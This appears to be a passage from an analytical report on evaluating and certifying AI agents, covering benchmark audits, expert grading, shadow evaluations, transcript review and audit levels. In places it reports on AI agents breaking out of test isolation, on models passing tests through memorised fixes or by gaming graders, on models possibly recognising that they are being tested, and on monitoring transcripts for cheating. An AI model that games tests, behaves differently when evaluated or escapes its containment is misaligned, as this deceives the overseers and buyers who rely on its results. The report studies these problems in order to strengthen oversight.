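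It therefore makes sense to match a test's realism to what it measures. A test of hacking ability can take place in strict isolation, with the agent told truthfully about the setting, because a success demonstrates the ability even if the agent knows it is being tested. A test of conduct gains more from replayed conversations and simulated tools, which can look real without touching outside systems. Live services are easier to justify for tasks such as publishing an app, where mistakes do limited damage, provided someone can stop the agent in time. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, restrict the connections an agent can make and monitor tests while they run. The isolation itself also needs testing, since OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs.

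Replaying past conversations is the safest of the realistic methods, but privacy limits which conversations can be used and who can use them. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations it replayed and included only users who allow their data to be used to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business customers, so its forecasts may not hold for them. Outside evaluators cannot access these conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. WildChat also contains replies from older OpenAI models, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain detectable even after an evaluator replaces the last nine messages. Independent evaluators can still replay public conversations, but the developer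 has better data for judging its own model.

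## What it costs to check a result

OpenAI can compare a forecast about its model with what happens after release, but most people who rely on a test result have only the published figure. Checking that figure involves two separate jobs. One is to show that the test is sound, meaning that a capable system can do the tasks as described and the grader accepts good work and rejects bad work. The other is to show that the result is genuine, meaning that the system earned its score without contamination, solution lookup, grader gaming or a lucky run.

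Auditing a test takes less work per result when evaluators reuse the test more often. If experts need 1,000 reviews to audit a fixed benchmark and evaluators then use it on 50 models, the audit takes 20 reviews per result. Evaluators may use an open-ended task for only one or two runs, so the work of checking it is spread over far fewer results.

| | Fixed benchmark | Open-ended evaluation |
|---|---|---|
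| Showing that the test is sound | Experts check hundreds of items and their graders, but all later results share the cost | Experts check one task or a few, but have to start again with each new task |
| Showing that a result is genuine | Software computes the score and does most of the searching for contamination and cheating | Experts judge the finished work and study the transcript of each run |
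| Ruling out luck | Hundreds of items keep the margin of error small | One or a few runs leave a very wide margin |

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified came from an unusually thorough check. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that the reviewers still missed many flaws.

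For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

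The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%.

Faulty tests also favour contaminated models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that wasn't explicitly specified in the description, and in its reasoning, the model gave roughly the software version that had introduced it. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass such a test, while an equally able model that has never seen it will probably fail.

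OpenAI needed a separate investigation to look for contamination. For each problem, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to get each of three other models to reproduce details of the description or the fix from memory. With 500 problems, that is up to 22,500 exchanges. A judge model rated the answers, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce details of some problems, but this doesn't show how much memorization raised their scores.

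Anyone comparing published scores also has to check which problems each developer used. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, while Epoch leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. A model that scores 80% on 477 problems could score between 76.3% and 80.9% on all 500.

After its audit, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it has since withdrawn that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then inspected the code, ran the tests and wrote summaries, which a researcher used to decide whether each flagged task was broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task. The agents and the researcher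 found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Even at the lowest count, with 200 tasks broken and 531 sound, a model that scores 80.3% by passing 587 tasks must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed what an overly strict test required, or passed a weak test with an incomplete fix. Engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

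Checking by engineers took 1,430 reviews. Checking by agents took far less human time but found about a fifth fewer broken tasks, so it is better for deciding where to look than for declaring a benchmark sound.

### Errors in a mathematics benchmark

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a program compares each answer with the key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set and found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

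By then the benchmark was 19 months old. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Many of the old scores had therefore been too low, whereas gaming inflates scores. The errors made little difference to people who used the benchmark only to rank models.

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. If checking one takes four hours, reviewing the original 350 problems once would require 1,400 hours of work by scarce specialists. Epoch has to find or hire them itself, because all but 12 of the problems are private and outsiders can't see the rest to report errors.

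*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch's newer benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, consists of 68 open conjectures that an AI system has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program checks every step, so the benchmark needs no answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Attempting all 68 problems can cost $20,400, but checking the proofs costs almost nothing.

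The remaining work is to make sure that each conjecture is stated correctly in Lean, since the program would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that 50 of the 68 statements came from an existing Google project and that Epoch had AI write the other 18. Epoch's staff acknowledge that they aren't Lean experts and may have missed errors. Still, the benchmark shows that hard tasks can be easy to check when someone can state exactly what counts as success, though few office tasks meet that condition.

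### Would a maintainer accept the work?

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from problems that a model often failed, which helped it find correct work that the tests reject but made it likely to miss bad work that they accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looks for that bad work. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's problems, from three of its 12 projects, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them.

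People's verdicts vary, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted every one of these at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is:

34 / 68 = 50%

On this scale, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below the automatic test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

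The evidence that a gap exists is strong, but its size is less certain. The 68% comes from only 47 human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, though others failed to fix the bug or broke something else. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after criticism. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of these problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

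One of METR's side checks seems to contradict OpenAI, but the two measured different things. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one problem (3.7%). They judged solutions that models had submitted, which may have had other faults, while OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. OpenAI also picked problems that were giving a model trouble. And with only 27 problems, METR's true figure could be as high as 19%.

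### Expert graders and their substitute

Evaluators can avoid the gap between automatic tests and human standards by having people grade the work. *GDPval* (2025) does this for office work in 44 occupations, with at least 30 tasks for each. For its main measure, experts compare two pieces of work side by side. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, paying experts to design tasks, write rubrics and grade results is prohibitively expensive for anyone without OpenAI's money.

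The researchers therefore trained an automated grader and made it available for 220 public tasks. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of notes on the benchmark, reports 66% agreement between the grader and human experts and 71% between one expert and another.

The automated grader looks almost as good as an expert by this comparison, but mostly because experts disagree so often. Suppose that one of the two pieces of work is always better and that graders make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right 82.4% of the time would then agree in 71% of cases:

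0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71

Under the same assumptions, the automated grader is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time and would cost three times as much as one expert.

Larger samples don't remove these mistakes. If a model's work is really better than the professional's on 80% of tasks, the measured figure would be about 69% with single experts and about 65% with the automated grader, because random mistakes pull the result towards 50%. An evaluator who knew the grader's error rate could correct for this, but the rate seems to depend on whose work is being graded. According to the notes, the GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models. The notes call this self-bias, although lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader favoured those models.

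Both agreement rates were highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. So as models improve, evaluators will probably need more experts per task to reach the same confidence. According to Transformer, the GDPval researchers don't consider their grader a full substitute for experts.

### Shadow evaluations

GDPval's experts compare finished documents. Research takes longer to judge because a reviewer has to decide whether the question, experiments and conclusions fit together. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a trustworthy way to judge research done by AI agents.

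They had reasons to avoid the usual alternative of sending AI-written papers to a conference for blind review. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that were accepted.

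In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent is asked the central question of a paper that is finished but not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't find the paper's results online or remember them from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, known as Personas and TabPFN. Personas examined the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. TabPFN covered models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect that new data no longer resemble the old. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising answers and helped set the budgets.

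Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, the harness from the App Store experiment. For each question, it had $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The limit was five days, but the researchers added a sixth when the agents submitted papers that their own reviewing model still rated a weak reject. The researchers also fixed a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite.

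The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper scored 1, a strong reject. The reviewers were confident in both verdicts. They objected to badly justified data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow, and prose that was very hard to understand. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and then claimed that no usable signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

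The agents were much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The transcripts show where the research went wrong:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.
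- They answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the days that remained.
- They managed time and money badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, gives their final spending as $1,130 and $1,235.
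- They lost track of instructions, including the limits on length and the minimum time for exploration.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, says that they spent more than a hundred hours analysing the transcripts. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is over $5,000, about twice the cost of the two agents' model use, not counting the authors' time reviewing the papers.

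All this work makes the two verdicts fairly convincing, but two papers are too few to represent AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. To limit the influence of these doubts, the team did practice runs to improve the harness and gave the agents generous budgets. It also asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand, to record their disagreement and uncertainty. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

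The team also repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It used more realistic data but again produced no new contribution, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures.

Outsiders can check only part of the study. One of the two papers is still unpublished, so the team has withheld that agent's paper and detailed logs. The other is now public, so a later agent with web access could look up the answer. New tests will need new unpublished papers and authors willing to review the results.

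AI reviewers would make shadow evaluations much cheaper. In up to 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults the human experts later found. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" to work the experts rejected outright, and an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewing model recognises good research.

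### Transcript review by models

A team can spend a hundred hours on a handful of runs, but an evaluator with thousands of transcripts has to leave most of the reading to models. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American centre, does this. Three reviewing models get the transcript, its score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore, and has a category for any other cheating. A separate flag marks cases where cheating produced the solution.

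Each of three reviewing models flags suspicious messages, explains why and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case if the average rating is at least 5. If the ratings are 9, 3 and 2, the average is 4.7, so CAISI doesn't count the case despite one model's high rating. A lower threshold would include it, but would also produce more false alarms.

CAISI's description gives no rates for false alarms or missed cases, so the example here uses invented ones. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, the rate CAISI found on Cybench. The models catch 27 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the honest transcripts, or about 100. People then have to read about 127 transcripts instead of 10,000, and about four in five of those are honest. These false alarms take up time but do no further harm if the readers recognise them.

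Missed cases are harder to deal with because nobody knows which transcripts contain them. If the evaluator read a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that the rate among all unflagged transcripts was below 1%. But 1% of 9,873 transcripts is 99 cases, more than three times as many as the models caught. To lower that limit to ten cases, the evaluator would have to read nearly 3,000 transcripts.

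The longest transcripts have hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for any person to read. Reading 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, would take 5,000 hours at 250 words a minute. A model that can take in a million tokens at once would have to read them in at least 100 pieces. It could then miss cheating that can only be seen by comparing pieces, such as an answer that the agent finds on the first day and uses on the fourth. Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding a second agent to watch the run as it happens, which could also catch an invented phone number before it reaches Apple.

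### How many runs a claim needs

Even a sound test that no one has gamed can mislead if it has too few runs. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 500 tasks but 18 points with five. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Comparing two agents takes more runs than most open-ended tests can practically include. If their true success rates are 80% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 80 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

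Often the more important question is how rarely a system fails. If it fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5% for a system that fails exactly 1% of the time:

0.99ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

So about 300 runs without a failure are enough, and in general the number needed is about three divided by the failure rate. Two realistic prices come from the App Store experiment, whose agent spent $25 building and submitting the app and about $1,000 on the whole run.

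| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure | Cost at $25 a run | Cost at $1,000 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $750 | $30,000 |
| 5% | 60 | $1,500 | $60,000 |
| 1% | 300 | $7,500 | $300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $75,000 | $3 million |

These figures assume that no run fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the evaluator decides beforehand to allow one failure, the same confidence requires 473 runs.

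Someone also has to check that each run really succeeded. One hour of review per run, at an assumed $50, adds $15,000 to the cost of 300 runs. That is twice the cost of running the agent if each run costs $25, but only a twentieth if each costs $1,000. Reviewing runs as closely as in the shadow evaluations would be far more expensive. The team's hundred hours averages 20 hours for each of its five runs, including pilots. At that rate, reviewing 300 runs would take 6,000 hours and cost $300,000. If the reviewers miss one failure in five, the evaluator needs about 373 apparently clean runs instead of 300.

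The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same, which money can't always ensure. Three hundred submissions to the App Store would probably violate both assumptions, since Apple could notice the similar apps and change how it reviews them. An evaluator can reset everything between runs in a sandbox, but the failure rate measured there may differ from the rate in the real store.

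## What a certificate requires of a test

Few buyers have the resources to check a test result themselves. A certificate lets them rely on an independent body that has checked it. That body must decide yes or no and defend its decision if the applicant objects, so a test that is good enough for research may not be good enough for certification.

### Certification, audit and accreditation

The usual definitions of attestation and certification come from ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard revised in 2020. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the standard's wording, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Such a statement by a company about its own product is a declaration. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. Certification gives assurance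 but isn't in itself a legal guarantee.

Evaluations and audits can supply the evidence for that decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation behind it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Either can end without a verdict. METR, for example, published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and considered none of them robust. A certifier with the same evidence would have had to refuse a certificate.

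An accreditation body attests that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent, but does not evaluate the products that the certifier later approves.

### Certifying a company or its product

Many certificates concern a company's management system, the policies, responsibilities and internal checks it uses to run its work. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), by a since-dissolved association of accreditation bodies, notes that people mostly associate certification with two standards of this kind, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for organisations that develop or use AI. To certify a company under it, an auditor checks whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems.

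ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for models. A company could in principle hold the certificate and sell an agent that gets one refund in ten wrong, as long as it had procedures for finding and handling such errors. The certificate remains useful when models change every few months, because the procedures usually change more slowly. But a shop that wants to know how often an agent will make mistakes needs a certificate for the agent itself.

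### What a product certificate needs

A certifier can only attest that a product meets specified requirements, so a certificate needs a bounded claim about use. "Safe" is too vague to test, but a maximum rate of wrong refunds in English-language chats is specific enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out four steps for drawing a conclusion from a score: define the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The certifier has to narrow the conclusion, because most buyers will see only the certificate.

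The certifier also has to set the pass mark before it sees any results, so that it can't choose one to suit the applicant. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, metrics and criteria for success in advance. The rules should also cover repeat applications. An agent that falls just short of the standard might have a 5% chance of passing by luck. If its developer applies ten times and each test uses new tasks, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. A certifier can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, or by requiring evidence of a real improvement before each new one.

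Another assessor who repeats the test should reach the same decision, so the certifier has to record its procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for someone else to follow. Where people judge the work, the certifier also needs several judges, since experts often disagree, as they did in the GDPval study.

A certificate has to identify the exact versions of the model and the harness. Brundage and colleagues warn of configuration drift, in which a system's behaviour changes although the model stays the same. A developer might give the system a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. The certifier therefore has to check that customers get the configuration it tested.

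Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may not be independent, because it may hope for repeat business from a satisfied client. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues think the threshold may have to be higher for auditors of leading AI companies, because there are so few of these companies. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and they propose waiting periods for people who move between an audit firm and a company it audits.

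Applicants need a way to appeal, since tests can be wrong. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, so a developer that narrowly failed such a test would have good reason to object. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, with arbitration for remaining disputes. Appeals are harder when the tasks are secret, because the applicant can't challenge a task it hasn't seen. The certifier could disclose only the disputed tasks and then stop using them.

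Finally, a certificate needs rules for when it expires. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) added "expiry" and "restoration" to its defined terms. Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which a certificate lapses or drops to a lower level when a material change occurs. Aviation and information security already have such rules. But the AI field has no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new assessment, and AI developers update their systems far more often than aircraft makers do.

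### How the two designs compare

| Requirement | Fixed benchmark | Open-ended evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded claim | Clear, but developers can train for exactly what it covers | Can reveal failures that nobody thought to list, but covers few cases |
| Pass mark set in advance | Easy to express as a score | Hard to set when success is a matter of judgement |
| Repeatable result | Yes, while the items stay out of training data | Weak, because judges and conditions vary |
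| Identified version | Easy to record and cheap to retest | Easy to record but expensive to retest |
| Independence | A program can grade, though someone still chooses the items | Judges have more discretion, so their interests matter more |
| Appeal | The applicant can point to a faulty item | The applicant has to argue against an expert's opinion |
| Expiry after changes | The certifier can rerun the test after each update | A new assessment may take weeks |

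Fixed benchmarks do better on most of these requirements, but even a test that meets them all is worthless if it no longer measures what is being certified. Open-ended evaluations are better at showing that this has happened. They can also reveal failures that nobody foresaw, and a certifier that rejects an applicant under a rule written after the application will probably lose the appeal. It would be fairer to refuse the certificate only if the failure contradicts the stated claim, and otherwise to add the problem to the next edition of the test.

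A certificate is easier to combine with realism than with open-endedness. Evaluators can move a test into real conditions and keep the same measurement and pass mark. Researchers exposed the best-known failure of a product certificate this way.

### The cars that recognised a test

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. To measure nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, laboratories run the car on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes how Volkswagen installed software that recognised this test and turned on full emissions controls only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The software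 was in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. Two of the cars emitted about half the limit or less in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both as Volkswagens.

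The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. The laboratory sequence doesn't include such hills, so a high reading on the road doesn't prove cheating. The researchers had found a gap between the test and real driving, and regulators then had to find the cause. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation.

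By then the cars had been passing emissions tests for years, although the road-test project that exposed them was cheap, with funding of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

American regulators kept the standard test and added unpredictable ones. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers to expect additional tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use. The European Union introduced a road test in 2017, which, according to DieselNet's *EU*, forced carmakers to adopt more robust emissions controls. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) says that one road test at approval can't cover every kind of traffic and weather, and therefore calls for further tests on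 cars already in use. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission can now suspend or withdraw a model's approval.

Volkswagen deliberately designed its software to detect tests, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. The effect on a certificate is the same, but the AI case may be harder to prove. Investigators can look for a test-detecting routine in a car's software, but Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably tell from a model's internal activity whether it had recognised a test. Comparing certified performance with performance in real use doesn't require finding the mechanism.

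### Protection on the tested side

A certificate can also mislead when nobody cheats. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates how well cars protect people in crashes but doesn't certify them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a car strikes a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, always on the driver's side. By mid-2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good".

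The institute then took seven small SUVs rated good on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's side of the Toyota RAV4 than into the driver's side, and its door came open. Normal variation between tests could account for the small differences in two of the cars, but four had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side.

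The improvement for drivers was real, and the institute had encouraged carmakers to start with driver protection if that let them fix more models quickly. The rating became misleading only if buyers took it to cover everyone in the front seats. A developer creates the same problem by presenting better geometry scores as an improvement in mathematics as a whole.

An older crash test, which uses 40% of the car's width, showed little difference between the two sides. The institute checked two cars and said a likely reason was that carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run this test on the other side. No other organisation ran the narrower test, so carmakers had less reason to protect both sides. This is a reason to have several AI certifiers with different tests, even if their results are harder to compare.

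IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) reports that, of the next seven small SUVs, five were rated good, one marginal and one poor. The poor one was the Ford Escape. *2018 Ford Escape Fails New Crash Test* explains that Ford had strengthened the driver's side from the 2017 model onwards but had not made the same changes on the passenger side. These seven SUVs were different cars from the earlier seven, so the better results don't prove that the new rating caused the improvement.

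### An illustration: certifying a refund agent

The following hypothetical scheme, with invented figures, shows how a certifier could combine the designs. An online shop wants an AI agent to handle customers' refund requests. The agent reads the customer's messages, looks up the order, applies the shop's written policy and either pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff.

The certificate states that one named version of the agent makes a wrong decision in fewer than 1% of requests. It covers written requests in English for household goods, up to $200. A decision is wrong if the agent pays the wrong amount, refuses a valid request or fails to pass on a case that the policy reserves for staff. A shop that sells concert tickets or takes requests by phone couldn't rely on the certificate.

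The certifier builds a sealed bank of 20,000 tasks, each with a simulated customer, an order history and a correct outcome that two people have independently agreed on. It publishes the kinds of request in the bank and their proportions but not the tasks, as Truong and colleagues recommend. For each application, it draws 1,050 tasks at random, and a program compares the payments with the correct outcomes. The certifier uses each task only once to guard against leaks, so the bank covers 19 applications.

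The agent passes this stage if it gets no more than five of the 1,050 tasks wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about 5% of the time, while one with an error rate of 0.3% would pass about 90% of the time. The certifier could instead have required 300 tasks without a mistake, but the agent with the 0.3% error rate would then fail 59% of the time.

Reviewers then read the transcripts of every wrong decision and of 300 random correct ones. They look for correct decisions the agent reached in the wrong way, for instance by finding the expected outcome in the test database. They also look for harm that the payment record doesn't show, such as giving one customer's address to another.

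Random tasks are a poor test of whether an agent can be defrauded, because fraudsters look for whatever works. In the open-ended part of the scheme, testers spend a week trying to talk the agent into improper refunds, as journalists did with the Claude-run shop. To keep the result from being arbitrary, the certifier announces beforehand that any payment above $200 means failure. The report describes any other weaknesses the testers find, and the certifier adds them to the task bank. The shop could also set the $200 limit in its payment system, which would be more reliable than any test of the agent's behaviour.

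A supervised trial then corresponds to the road test. The agent handles 2,000 real requests, and a member of staff confirms each decision before it takes effect. The agent passes if it makes at most 12 wrong decisions, which again gives an agent with a 1% error rate less than a 5% chance of passing. Comparing the results with those from the sealed tasks is just as useful. If the agent made three mistakes in 1,050 sealed tasks but 40 in the trial, its error rate would have risen from 0.3% to 2%, far too large an increase to be due to chance. The certifier would have to find out whether the task bank lacked common kinds of request or the agent had recognised that the sealed tasks were a test.

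After certification, reviewers check 500 random decisions a month and suspend the certificate if they find six or more mistakes. An agent that still has an error rate of 0.3% would trigger a suspension in about one month in 220. If the error rate has risen to 2%, the chance of suspension in the first month is 93%. The certificate also lapses whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund limit, and the agent has to pass a newly drawn set of tasks to restore it. If the agent runs on another company's model, its developer needs a contract that guarantees notice of changes to that model.

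The scheme works because refunds have a written policy, errors are easy to count and staff can step in before any money moves. A comparable claim would be much harder to write for a research agent, since experts may disagree on what counts as a good result.

### AVERI's assurance levels

The most detailed published proposal comes from AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief. Brundage and his colleagues want outside auditors to examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much access auditors get and how much they must take on trust.

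| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; deeper system access, internal documents and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
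| 3 | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and undisclosed large training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

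The cost estimates are very uncertain. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all leading AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares level 1 with the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become feasible in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

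These levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "level 2" in an advertisement may well mistake it for a safety grade, so the level should always appear next to the conclusion it supports.

Brundage and colleagues focus on whole companies because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about its maker. A company may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. Components that are safe individually can also be dangerous together, for instance when an agent links several harmless tools.

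Their argument is persuasive for risks such as model theft, which depend on the whole company's security. They also hold that an audit of a company that builds on another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. This seems too strict for the refund agent, because the certifier can measure the finished product's error rate directly. However, the certifier would need to know more about the underlying model to rule out hidden weaknesses that neither the tests nor the trial triggered.

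The industry is more cautious. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal safety processes. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits can't replace internal work, but they want common terms for audit contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and an oversight body that can revoke auditors' accreditation.

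### The objection to a general certificate of safety

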